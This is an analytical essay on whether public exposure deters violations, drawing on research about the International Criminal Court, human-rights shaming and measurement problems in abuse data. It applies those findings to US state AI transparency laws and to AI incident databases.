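# Does Public Exposure Deter Violations? Evidence from the International Criminal Court and What It Implies for AI Transparency Rules

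## What does it mean to say that exposure deters?

Exposure means making a violation, or a poor record, known to people outside the organisation responsible. Human rights groups, journalists, courts and regulators all use it in the hope that those they expose will stop, or that others will hold back for fear of the same treatment. People have long disagreed about whether this works. Researchers have tested it most closely on the International Criminal Court (ICC), a tribunal in The Hague that tries individuals for atrocities. They have also studied governments that outsiders condemn and companies whose safety failures become public.

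The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence because several American states govern the most advanced models mainly through disclosure rather than licences or bans. California passed such a law in September 2025 and New York in December. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law for models that bring in more than $500 million a year (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). These laws require companies to publish how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents.

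SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included yearly outside audits and fines of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeat violations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares those terms with the 2025 law, which caps fines at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois law starts to apply. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift from liability towards transparency in bills from three states, and attributed it partly to the fight over SB 1047. With fines that small, much of these laws' effect has to come from how customers, staff, journalists and courts use the information.

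The duties fall on developers, the companies that build AI systems. A deployer uses a system, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic model or a bank that answers its customers through a chatbot. A company can be both. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, New York's law does not regulate deployers as a separate class. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's uses, tests and limits; the long versions for leading models are called system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. An incident report describes an event in which a system did harm or came close to it, and the state laws require such reports for what they call critical safety incidents.

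### How the International Criminal Court works

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, dates from July 1998 and took effect on 1 July 2002. The court cannot try crimes committed before it took effect. The ICC's *The crimes* describes the four crimes the court can try. Genocide is the attempt to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture or deportation committed as part of a large-scale attack on civilians. War crimes are grave breaches of the laws of armed conflict, such as the use of child soldiers. Aggression is one state's use of armed force against another, and the court has had jurisdiction over it only since July 2018. The ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021) allows the court to try only people, not states or companies.

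A state that ratifies the Statute accepts the ICC's jurisdiction over crimes committed on its territory, or by its nationals anywhere. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation in a country that never joined, as it did for Darfur and Libya. In September 2026 the court had 125 members. Five of them (Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad) had announced that they would leave, as Quell (2026) reported in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*.

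A case starts with a preliminary examination, in which the prosecutor decides whether a full investigation is warranted. Coalition for the ICC's *ICC preliminary examinations* explains that a member state, the Security Council, or information from a campaign group or private individual can prompt one. The prosecutor considers whether there is enough evidence, whether the crimes are grave enough, whether national courts are already dealing with them, and whether an investigation would serve the interests of justice. A prosecutor who wants to investigate without a referral also needs the judges' permission. Once the investigation identifies a suspect, the prosecutor asks the judges for an arrest warrant, or for a summons if the suspect seems likely to come voluntarily. After the suspect appears, judges decide at a hearing whether the charges justify a trial. Three trial judges then hear the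 case and can impose up to 30 years in prison, or life in exceptional circumstances. Both sides can appeal.

Under the principle of complementarity, the ICC must turn away a case that a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting, and may step in only where the state is unwilling or unable to do so. The Statute treats a state as unwilling if its proceedings are meant to shield the accused, are unjustifiably delayed, or lack independence. A government that fears a trial in The Hague can lawfully avoid it by holding a genuine one at home. Some of whatever influence the court has may therefore appear in domestic courts rather than in its own cases.

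The ICC has no police force and depends on governments to arrest suspects and hand them over, which they often don't do. University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* counts more than 60 arrest warrants and 32 defendants still at large in early 2026. It also counts 4 acquittals and 13 convictions, only seven of them for international crimes and the rest for witness tampering. No trial can begin without the accused in the room. For those 32 people, the warrant has so far amounted to a public accusation and the risk of arrest if they travel to a country that cooperates with the court. This makes the court a useful test of exposure, because if it changes behaviour at all, prison can't be the whole reason.

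The risk of arrest is real, though. The Philippines left the court in 2019 while the prosecutor was looking into the killings in its anti-drug campaign. The court kept jurisdiction over earlier crimes, and by September 2026 the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, was in ICC custody awaiting trial.

The court's political support has weakened. According to Quell, the United States has sanctioned a dozen of its staff, and in July 2026 it began a campaign to persuade member states to quit. Chad announced its exit four days after a call from an American official. AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026) reports that in the same month 82 of the 125 members voted to dismiss the prosecutor over disputed allegations of sexual assault. The members plan to elect his successor in December 2027. Most of the research on the ICC covers its first two decades, when the court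 probably had more political support than it does now.

### Publicity, legal threat and self-disclosure

People who argue over whether exposure deters violations often mean different things by "exposure". They may mean publicity alone, publicity backed by a legal threat, or a duty to disclose information about oneself.

Publicity alone means that an outsider reveals or condemns conduct but has no power to punish it. Naming and shaming, the public condemnation of an identified actor, usually takes this form. Amnesty International's *Report on Torture* (1973) named governments that tortured prisoners when no international court could try the people responsible. In AI, *Gender Shades* (2018), by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, reported that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned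 men. Buolamwini and Gebru had no authority over the companies that sold the programs.

A public ICC investigation combines publicity with a legal threat. Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, gives the example of Khan al-Ahmar, a Bedouin village that the Israeli government had planned to demolish. In 2019 Israel's foreign minister confirmed that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had held off for fear of provoking further steps by the ICC prosecutor. The government may have used the court as an excuse for a delay that had other causes, so the minister's statement is weak evidence of deterrence, but it shows what deterrence would look like. Similarly, in March 2023 Italy's data protection authority publicly ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT and warned of a heavy fine. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and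 restored it about four weeks later, with new privacy notices and an age check. The order alone might well have been enough, so it is impossible to tell how much the publicity added.

Legal threat can also come without publicity. According to Parliamentarians for Global Action, ICC judges issued a sealed warrant for Khaled El Hishri, a former senior official of Libya's Mitiga Prison. He was in the court's custody by December 2025. Secrecy makes an arrest easier, but a warrant can't frighten anyone while it stays secret. A study that counts warrants as exposure therefore has to use the date each became public.

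A self-disclosure duty requires an actor to reveal information about itself. If a state persuades the ICC prosecutor to stand aside while it investigates its own people, the prosecutor may ask it for periodic progress reports, and member states must answer. The UN Convention against Torture goes further and requires every member to report regularly on what it has done to prevent torture. The US state AI laws also impose self-disclosure duties. The actor chooses the wording and often what to measure. Legal penalties apply mainly to silence, false statements and, in California, breaking one's own published promises, even though the underlying danger can be lawful.

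Self-disclosure is therefore an odd sort of exposure, and sometimes it isn't exposure at all. A safety framework gives outsiders something to hold the company to, but it leads to exposure only if somebody later compares the promise with the conduct. A model card can reveal a poor record, but only on the tests that the developer ran and chose to write up. An incident report comes closest to exposure, since it concerns something that has already gone wrong, but if it stays in a state agency's files, it exposes the company only to a few officials.

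### What counts as deterring

The standard form of deterrence theory, which Dutton and Alleblas cite, predicts that a credible threat of legal punishment will keep people from committing crimes. Research on exposure extends this logic to threats beyond legal punishment, such as the loss of aid, customers or standing. General deterrence occurs when actors who have not been exposed refrain from violations because they fear the same consequences as those who have. Specific deterrence occurs when an actor who has been exposed does not repeat the violation.

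Dancy (2017), in *Searching for Deterrence at the International Criminal Court*, complains that people also use "deterrence" to mean compellence. Dancy uses compellence to mean ending a civil war already under way, but the term can also cover making someone stop any war or abuse in progress. Compellence requires much more of its target than deterrence does. A commander who has not yet ordered a massacre can refrain without anyone knowing, but one in the middle of a war has to give something up in public, perhaps to enemies who want revenge.

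The court may succeed at deterring atrocities and fail at compellence, such as getting leaders to end a war. In Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, the political scientist Alyssa Prorok reads the evidence as showing that ICC involvement reduces atrocities. Prorok's own study of civil conflicts in 48 countries, over the court's first eleven years, found no sign that ICC involvement helps to end wars, and found that it can prolong them where leaders expect no punishment at home. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, stayed away from the signing of a peace accord in April 2008 because he feared arrest. That was a failure of compellence, but it is almost no evidence about whether other rebel leaders, watching Kony, behaved better.

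The same distinctions apply to AI companies. General deterrence occurs when a developer tests its next model more carefully because a rival has just been embarrassed, and specific deterrence occurs when the embarrassed rival does not repeat the mistake. OpenAI's withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy was compellence, since the service was already running. Dancy's 2024 chapter adds a middle category, targeted deterrence, which works on a high-risk group instead of the whole population. For the most advanced models, that group is a handful of companies that all watch one another, so general and targeted deterrence are nearly the same.

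That chapter also separates deterrence, which works through fear of a cost, from prevention, which is any reduction in the crime by any route. The Rome Statute refers to contributing to "the prevention of such crimes" and never mentions deterrence. Another route to prevention is what Dancy calls expression, in which a court condemns an act and people come to see it as wrong whether or not they expect to be punished for it.

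Dancy tries to separate deterrence from the expression of norms by using the length and number of sentences to measure expression, and earlier steps such as the opening of trials to measure deterrence. More punishment by international courts is associated with less atrocity-level violence over time, and Dancy concludes that the courts prevent violence mostly by expressing norms. But the measure is shaky because a long sentence both condemns the crime and threatens future offenders with harsher punishment, so a fall in violence after long sentences fits either explanation.

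The difference is easier to see with companies. Suppose the makers of a face-analysis program learn from a published test that it fails on dark-skinned women, and they fix it because they hadn't known. Exposure has then prevented a harm without deterring anyone. If they had known all along and fixed it only once customers could see the results, they acted out of fear, and that fear would also have to make them fix every flaw that only they can see.

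## How could exposure change what people do?

Fear is the easiest of these routes to write down exactly. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice like any other, in which people compare what they would gain with the punishment they expect. The political scientists Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, apply that reasoning to the ICC and count informal costs alongside legal ones. Their argument amounts to an inequality. An actor refrains from a violation when

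p(L + S) > G

where p is the chance of exposure, L the legal cost that exposure brings, S the social cost, and G the gain from the violation.

Suppose a militia commander would gain 100 units of benefit by driving the people out of a village. There is a 0.3 chance that outsiders find out, in which case a court would impose a punishment equal to a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is less than the gain, so the commander goes ahead. Now suppose foreign backers would also respond to exposure by cutting off money and weapons, a further loss of 300. The expected loss rises to 0.3 × (100 + 300) = 120, so the commander holds back. Without the backers' response, the court's punishment would have to exceed 333 to deter the commander.

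The commander might still get around this by keeping witnesses out of the area, which could cut the chance of exposure to 0.1 and the expected loss to 0.1 × 400 = 40. The gain might also be larger, perhaps 500 if the village sits on a supply route that decides the war, and then an expected loss of 120 would not deter the commander.

These numbers are invented and only show how the parts interact. Nobody can really measure a massacre and a lost aid budget in the same unit. The p that matters is the commander's own estimate. Jo and Simmons assume that would-be offenders know the risks, can weigh them and revise their estimates as events unfold, which may be unrealistic for a rebel leader who has only vaguely heard of the ICC. L is an average over everyone exposed, so if a court would impose a penalty of 1,000 but tries only one exposed person in ten, L is 100. The ICC's trouble with arrests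 therefore lowers L but not necessarily S, since a donor can act on a warrant without waiting for a trial.

The inequality applies only to decisions not yet made. A government that starts a crackdown expecting condemnation has already taken it into account, so it has little reason to change course when the condemnation arrives. Kaire (2024), in *Get the word out*, argues that researchers who ask only whether campaigns stop ongoing abuse therefore overlook the governments that never started. Kaire's *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool*, published by OpenGlobalRights, gives the example of the Zapatistas, a small guerrilla group that fought for the political inclusion of indigenous people in Mexico. The army surrounded them soon after they took up arms in 1994. The government had a long history of repressing dissent, but journalists and campaigners across the world were watching, and it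 chose to negotiate. One case can't rule out other motives for the talks, and deterrence is generally hard to detect because abuse that never happened leaves little trace.

### Certainty and severity

In the inequality, doubling p has exactly the same effect as doubling L + S. Criminologists have found that real offenders don't respond equally to the two. In the 1980s, the belief that harsh punishment deters crime helped to lengthen American sentences. Since then, according to Jo and Simmons, a consensus has been growing that swift punishment, and especially likely punishment, deters more than severe punishment. Surveys and experiments support this view for offences from tax evasion to sexual assault. A large World Bank-affiliated study of developing countries also found that higher conviction rates tended to reduce crime, even after allowing for the death penalty.

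Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews the evidence on prison in more detail. In Florida, offending hardly dropped when people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. Much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. Severity did have some effect in California, where arrest rates were about 20% lower among people whose next serious conviction would bring 25 years or more. But in an experiment on unpaid court fines, people who faced a near-certain short stay in jail were much more likely to pay. Nagin concludes from such results that the chance of getting caught deters more than the length of the sentence, but that getting caught must still lead to something unpleasant. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers by the US National Institute of Justice, puts the case for certainty more strongly, but it is based on an earlier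 essay by Nagin and so adds little independent support.

Nagin's explanation fits the inequality well. Friends, relatives and employers react to the arrest itself, whatever sentence follows, and the losses they inflict can far exceed the legal penalty. A higher chance of exposure therefore raises the expected loss from both their reaction and the legal penalty, while a longer sentence raises only the expected legal penalty. If the commander's chance of exposure doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected loss rises from 120 to 240, but if the court doubles its punishment instead, the expected loss rises only to 150.

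How much the speed of punishment matters is less settled. Tyler (2024) ranks speed behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin points out that researchers have studied it far less than the other two, and that its effect is unclear even in theory, because anyone would rather pay a fine later, while a person facing prison may want to get it over with.

Most of this research concerns ordinary offenders in countries with working police forces. Jo and Simmons concede that criminologists have done very little work in the places where the ICC is most active. It is still a reasonable guess that a court which rarely catches anyone gains little by threatening longer sentences.

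### Legal costs, social costs and the audience

Jo and Simmons use the term prosecutorial deterrence for restraint that comes from fear of trial and official punishment. Anything that makes prosecution more likely should strengthen this deterrence, such as ratification, an ICC investigation, or a national law that lets domestic courts try the same crimes. It can restrain even people the court never arrests, because a suspect has fewer countries to flee to. One of their examples is Vicente Castaño, a Colombian paramilitary leader whose fear of the ICC reportedly helped persuade him to demobilise.

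Social deterrence is restraint that comes from fear of consequences other than legal penalties. A convicted thief may struggle to find work even where no rule bars employers from hiring thieves, because few want to. A government may lose aid, and a company may lose customers or employees. Jo and Simmons cite criminological studies in which the expected reaction of other people deterred at least as much as the legal penalty did.

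This second channel needs an audience that matters to the violator and can penalise it. A government that depends on foreign aid has such an audience. So does a rebel movement that wants its own state, since it will need other states to recognise it. An armed band that hides in rough country and wants nothing from outsiders has no such audience, so S stays close to zero however angry people abroad become.

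An audience that cares may still do nothing. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) explains why foreign governments rarely punish one another's abuses. Punishment burdens the government that carries it out, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Many violations are hard to detect and harder to verify. A bad human rights record is also a poor guide to whether a country will honour a trade deal or military alliance, so its partners have no obvious reason to avoid it.

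Large countries escape punishment most easily. In 2000, the 125 countries with human rights conditions in their preferential trade agreements had an average economic output of about $102 billion, compared with $469 billion for the 44 without them. S depends heavily on how much the audience would lose by acting, and a powerful violator can impose large losses.

Legal punishment and social pressure can also reinforce each other. A court warrant gives donors and voters a reason to take an accusation seriously, and people who care about the crime give prosecutors the evidence they need. Jo and Simmons therefore expect the ICC to influence even people it is unlikely to imprison. Their data on countries with a history of civil war support this for some governments and for rebels who seek legitimacy.

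### Change without fear

Exposure may also change conduct without frightening anybody. The most direct way is by teaching people something, as when the makers of a face-analysis program learned of errors they hadn't known about. Learning can also change a person's idea of what is acceptable. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) suggests that this happens to officials who must report regularly on their country's human rights record and discuss it with UN experts. Reporting also builds skill, since a ministry must collect figures before it can report them.

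Creamer and Simmons's business example is a 2010 American law that made companies disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. The early reports were nearly useless, because companies typically wrote that they couldn't tell. But some then began to trace their supplies, and outside auditors learned to certify sources as free of conflict. Creamer and Simmons don't test whether learning, rather than something else about reporting, produced the improvements they describe. If learning does change behavior, though, it has an advantage over fear, because a person who has come to see a practice as wrong has a reason to stop even when nobody is looking.

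Exposure can also give people inside an organisation or a country an argument they lacked. Simmons thinks treaties work mainly this way. A government that mildly favours abolishing the death penalty may never raise the issue. Once an international agreement on the subject is open for ratification, the government has to take a position, and silence starts to look like opposition. After ratification, judges can cite the text and campaigners can demand that the state keep its word. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture, and later governments used it to hold him accountable. A published finding could give the same kind of argument to an engineer or a civil servant who has been objecting in private, even if people outside have stopped paying attention.

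Finally, a public report can help outsiders act together. Several donors may each be willing to cut aid only if the others do, and a report they have all read gives them the same facts at the same time. If the violator expects this, the prospect of losing aid adds to S, and the report works through fear after all. If not, the donors may still be able to take away the money or weapons that the abuse requires. Publicity solves only part of the problem Simmons describes, because every government learns what happened but would still lose as much by acting on it.

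### How exposure could fail or backfire

Exposure is useless if the audience is indifferent, and some responses to it could make it harmful. The simplest is concealment, where the actor continues the violations but hides them better. A strong public reaction makes hiding more attractive. If the commander faces only the legal penalty of 100, cutting the chance of exposure from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the expected penalty by 20. With the social penalty of 300 added, the same cut lowers it by 80. A company deciding whether to report its own incident faces much the same calculation.

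Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, argues that a government under international review will combine reform with secrecy. It takes visible steps that suggest good faith, such as prosecuting officials for past abuses, and avoids steps that might reveal new evidence, such as setting up a truth commission. An observer who counted only the prosecutions would therefore judge the government too favorably.

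In displacement, unlike concealment, the actor switches to another violation that outsiders are less likely to notice. Suppose the commander could get 90 of the original 100 by cutting off the village's food, with a 0.1 chance of exposure. The expected loss from exposure is 40, which leaves a net gain of 50. An open attack would bring a net loss of 20, so the threat of exposure would prevent the attack but cause a famine. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton found that governments reduced some abuses after public condemnation but continued or increased others.

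Exposure may also provoke defiance. Writing in Public Seminar, the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the effect of criticism depends on who makes it. Criticism from an ally is credible, and the relationship gives the target a reason to listen, but the relationship also makes allies reluctant to criticise. A rival loses nothing by criticising, but the criticism is easy to dismiss as a smear and can make a leader popular at home for resisting it. If defying foreign critics wins the commander support worth 200, the expected social cost is 0.3 × (100 − 200) = −30, so the prospect of exposure gives the commander another reason to attack.

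Terman's example is a 2009 Ugandan bill that in some versions punished homosexuality with death. Western governments condemned it and threatened to cut aid, but many Ugandans came to see it as a symbol of national sovereignty, and parliament passed it unanimously. President Museveni, who by all accounts preferred a milder outcome, signed it in February 2014. Uganda's Constitutional Court annulled the law that August because parliament had passed it without a quorum.

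Snyder (2019) argues in *Backlash against human rights shaming* that defiance comes from emotion rather than calculation. When outsiders denounce a group's customs, its members sense contempt and respond with anger, denial or pride in the custom. On this account, shaming is least likely to backfire when it comes from inside the group and concerns a specific act that the target can change. A factual report on one practice should therefore be less likely to backfire than a denunciation of a whole people or culture.

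Publicity can also make other people less likely to obey a rule. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, point out that many people obey rules partly because they believe that others do. When they learn that violations are common, they conclude that breaking the rule carries less stigma than they had thought, which lowers the S that each of them expects. If a violation endangers others, as a secret nuclear weapons programme does, neighbours who learn of it may also break the rule in self-defence. Carnegie and Carson found that American leaders kept quiet about other countries' nuclear violations when they thought they couldn't reverse the violations and feared that more countries would follow.

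The last danger applies only to leaders. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, notes that dictators could once retire comfortably abroad, as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines did in Hawaii and Idi Amin of Uganda did in Saudi Arabia. A leader who has presided over atrocities and now expects arrest abroad has a reason to stay and fight. Jo and Simmons think it odd that critics call the ICC too weak to deter anyone and also blame it for frightening leaders into prolonging wars. Under the inequality, both could be true. An expected loss of 120 is too small to prevent a massacre worth 500 to the person who orders it. Once the massacre is over, that gain no longer depends on what the leader does next, but he still risks arrest if he retires abroad. If exile was only slightly more attractive than fighting on, 120 is enough to make him keep fighting.

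## How can anyone tell whether exposure worked?

Exposure could reduce violations, lead violators to hide them, or increase them, and only evidence about conduct can show which. The obvious comparisons, between exposed and unexposed actors or between one actor's conduct before and after exposure, can both be badly misleading.

### Who gets exposed

Campaigners, prosecutors and journalists don't choose their targets at random. Suppose the governments that outsiders condemn kill an average of 200 civilians a year, while the rest kill 20. In a simple comparison, condemnation would appear to multiply killing by ten, when in fact the killing attracted the condemnation. This false appearance of impact is called a selection effect, and it arises because the exposed cases already differed from the rest.

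Selection can also make exposure look more effective than it is. A government that has already decided to rein in its army may join the Rome Statute to advertise the decision. If killings then fall from 50 a year to 30, the treaty will appear to have caused the drop. Timing can have a similar effect. Suppose killings in another country swing between 80 and 120 a year with no trend, and outsiders condemn it after a year of 120. Killings the next year will be about 100 on average, a drop of a sixth that the condemnation did not cause.

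Attention depends on more than the severity of abuses. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) studied Amnesty International's background reports and press releases on 148 countries from 1986 to 2000. They tested whether the amount Amnesty published about a country depended on its power, foreign aid and media prominence as well as its human rights conditions, and found some strategic targeting. Two equally abusive governments may therefore have quite different chances of condemnation.

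### Threats that work

Kaire's argument implies that when the threat of exposure works, there is no violation to expose. Suppose fear of condemnation stops nine of ten governments that are considering a crackdown, and the tenth goes ahead and ignores the condemnation that follows. A researcher who studies condemnations will find one case and no effect, although the threat deterred the other nine governments.

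Kaire tries to avoid this problem by measuring the threat instead. The OpenGlobalRights article uses monitoring for this, defined as the amount of information available about a country's human rights and the network of people who produce it. Between 1976 and 2017, more monitoring was associated with less abuse, while condemnation itself made no difference. That fits Kaire's theory, but the same pattern would appear if decent governments let monitors in and brutal ones kept them out, so the result depends on how well the study controls for that difference.

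### What gets recorded

Exposure also affects what share of violations outsiders detect. Suppose a government commits 100 violations in a year and outsiders detect 40% of them. A campaign then brings in more investigators. The next year the government commits 80 violations and outsiders detect 60% of them. Recorded violations have risen by a fifth, from 40 to 48, even though actual violations have fallen by a fifth.

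Clark and Sikkink (2013), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, found signs of this problem in the two datasets that most statistical studies of human rights use. The Political Terror Scale rates each country from 1 to 5 by how widely state violence affects its population. The Cingranelli-Richards dataset (CIRI) adds up separate scores for political imprisonment, torture, killings and disappearances. Both datasets rely on the same annual reports by Amnesty and the US State Department.

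Those reports have changed a lot. In the early 1970s one State Department official had responsibility for human rights, and by the end of the Clinton administration its human rights bureau had more than 100 staff. According to Clark and Sikkink's 2010 draft, the department's average report on a Latin American country grew by about 344 words a year between 1981 and 2006. Countries with longer reports tended to get slightly worse scores, even after Clark and Sikkink controlled for the severity of abuse. An extra 100 words in an Amnesty report worsened the score by a little less than a hundredth of the scale. That effect is small, and the control for severity was rough. It relied on the score from the other organisation's report, and both organisations may have become stricter together.

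The way CIRI groups violations may matter more. In principle it gives its worst score for killings to any government that commits 50 or more in a year, so one that cut them from 5,000 to 60 would get the same score. When Clark and Sikkink compared both datasets with the deaths counted by Latin American truth commissions, the worst scores tended to persist after killings had declined. David Richards, one of CIRI's creators, disputed their use of word counts and of Latin American cases, and Clark and Sikkink replied in *Response to David L. Richards* (2016).

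*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) goes further and tries to correct the record of abuse for changes in monitoring. It argues that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. In 1999, for example, the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously put in a lesser category. The State Department's report on Guatemala had 3,930 words in 1981 and 32,064 in 2001. CIRI recorded frequent torture there in both years, but the later rating was based on far more information.

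In its simplest form, Fariss's model gives the chance that a country receives the worst mark as

P = F(α − βθ)

where θ is the government's true respect for rights, β is how closely the mark tracks it, and α is how strict the monitors are. F is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with F(0) = 0.5 and F(−1) ≈ 0.27. Let β be 1. A government with θ = 0, judged at strictness α = 0, has a 50% chance of the worst mark. If its respect for rights rises to 1 and the monitors stay the same, the chance drops to 27%. If strictness also rises to 1, the chance stays at 50%, and the improvement disappears from the record.

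Researchers see only the marks, so they can't tell from the marks alone whether α and θ have risen together. Fariss lets α change from year to year for marks that coders derive from the annual reports, but holds it constant for lists of genocides, mass killings and political executions. Those lists should be steadier, since the events are extreme and the compilers correct the lists as historians and truth commissions uncover more. Under this model, respect for rights has improved, whereas the usual scores show about 35 years without progress. Ratifying the UN Convention against Torture is also linked to greater respect for rights, although earlier studies had linked it to more abuse. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) makes the same argument about UN human rights treaties, that stricter monitoring hides real improvements.

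The model's result then depends on the lists of mass killings. In 2018 David Cingranelli, CIRI's other creator, and Mikhail Filippov replaced the model's data on lesser abuses, such as torture, with random numbers and got the same improving trend. When they let all the data influence the result on similar terms, the improvement vanished. Fariss defended the original finding in 2019. The random-number test seriously weakens any claim that the model shows a decline in torture. It weakens the claim that monitors became stricter much less, because that claim has support from outside the model.

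The recording problem usually makes exposure look less effective than it is, especially for torture, which is easy to hide. Counts of killings, which Jo and Simmons use for the ICC, should suffer less. But the problem can also make exposure look more effective than it is. Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases about American workplaces with large safety fines, where inspectors record violations only at the sites they visit. Suppose a town has one factory with 10 hazards and another with 4. Inspectors always visit the second, but visit the first only after an accident. Without publicity, the accident happens, and inspectors visit both factories and record an average of 7 hazards. With publicity, the first factory fixes 2 hazards, which is enough to prevent the accident. Inspectors then visit only the second factory and record an average of 4, although the true average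 is 6. Johnson therefore also looks separately at inspections that the regulator had scheduled in advance.

### Too few cases

Suppose outsiders expose six AI companies and four improve within a year. If each had an even chance of improving anyway, four or more would improve about a third of the time. If 40 of 60 companies improved, the chance of seeing at least that many would be below 1%. But there are only about a dozen leading AI developers, and they differ in size, products and owners. They also watch one another, so none is truly unexposed. Many of the ICC's 60 or so warrants concern the same conflicts, so they provide far fewer than 60 separate tests.

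### How researchers try to get round these problems

Most large studies use panel regression. The researcher builds a table with a row for each country in each year, then estimates how violations vary with exposure among rows that are similar in things like wealth, war and past violations. Many studies also compare each country only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of its permanent traits. But the table has no column for a president's private decision to reform. If that decision led to both ratification and fewer killings, the drop in killings will look like an effect of ratification. Adding controls can also hide a real effect. If exposure works by making donors cut aid, comparing countries that receive equal aid leaves that effect out of the estimate.

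In matching, researchers pair each condemned country with an uncondemned one that was similar beforehand, such as another poor country that was at war and had 100 killings a year, and discard cases that have no counterpart. This avoids comparing very different countries, such as Sudan and Sweden, but researchers can match countries only on things that somebody has measured. If the uncondemned country escaped condemnation because it had powerful friends, those friends may also have influenced how many people it killed.

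Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose killings fall from 100 to 70 in condemned countries and from 60 to 50 elsewhere over the same years. The estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20 fewer killings. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is right only if both would have changed by the same amount without the condemnation. Researchers can check only whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. General deterrence can make the estimate too low. If killings fell by 10 elsewhere because those governments saw what happened to the condemned ones, the true effect on the condemned countries was 30.

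When only one actor was exposed, a researcher can use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. If complaints about a company were falling by 5 a month before a scandal and by 10 a month after it, the estimated effect is the additional drop of 5 a month. The method requires many observations before and after the scandal, and it can't separate the scandal's effect from that of a new chief executive who arrived in the same month.

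Cutoff rules come closest to an experiment. If a regulator publicises fines above a set amount, firms just above and just below that amount should be nearly alike, and luck largely decides which of them get the publicity. Johnson checked this for the workplace press releases and found that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release from about 12% to 32%, while firms on either side showed no clear difference in earlier inspections, earlier violations or union presence. The results strictly apply only to firms near the cutoff, and most exposure follows no such rule. For example, no number of deaths automatically triggers an ICC warrant. The Illinois AI law has a $500 million threshold, but probably too few developers are near it for the method to work.

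Process tracing means reconstructing a single decision from minutes, memos and interviews, and looking for evidence that fits one explanation and not its rivals. For the Khan al-Ahmar demolition, a cabinet record in which lawyers warned about the ICC and ministers then agreed to wait would be far stronger evidence than the foreign minister's later statement. Dates can rule out an explanation: if a company had scheduled a repair before a newspaper revealed the fault, the article didn't cause the repair. But one case is weak evidence of how common the pattern is, and the people who know most about a decision often want credit for it or an excuse.

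### Counting AI incidents

None of these designs can fix a count that mostly measures attention, so it is hard to judge AI companies by their number of incidents. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public archive that editors compile largely from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that scans the news in several languages and counted a record 435 incidents in January 2026. Anyone who treated these counts as a measure of conduct would conclude that years of scandal had made AI companies behave worse.

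But more people are also using AI. If use doubled in 2025, a 55% rise in incidents would mean incidents per use fell by about 22%. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that this kind of measurement problem could undermine the new incident-reporting laws. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that increased media scrutiny explains part of the rise. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though that could just mean other AI news has grown faster.

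Incident counts also depend on editors' choices. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in the roundup for November to January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched the local press for older cases. Some entries describe events from as early as 2020. Conversely, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a dip in 2022 to limits in data collection. The OECD monitor's total of about 17,000 entries also includes hazards, a broad category that in September 2026 included a bank chief executive's warning about job losses.

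A survey that asks similar organisations the same question each year avoids some of this. In one such survey, by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and 8% did in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may really have increased, but the increase seems concentrated in a small group of organisations, which may have got better at noticing them.

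The databases are even weaker as evidence about particular companies. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, often because a news story about a scam doesn't identify the tool behind it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents and found only 48 with a tagged response from a developer, deployer or anyone else. Companies may also have acted in some of the other 95%, since a quiet repair would probably never make the news.

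Self-driving cars allow a direct check, because California requires companies to report their collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, used the AI Incident Database and the mandatory reports separately to judge what phase the problem had reached, such as whether incidents were still rare or spreading quickly. The two sets of judgements had an agreement score of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

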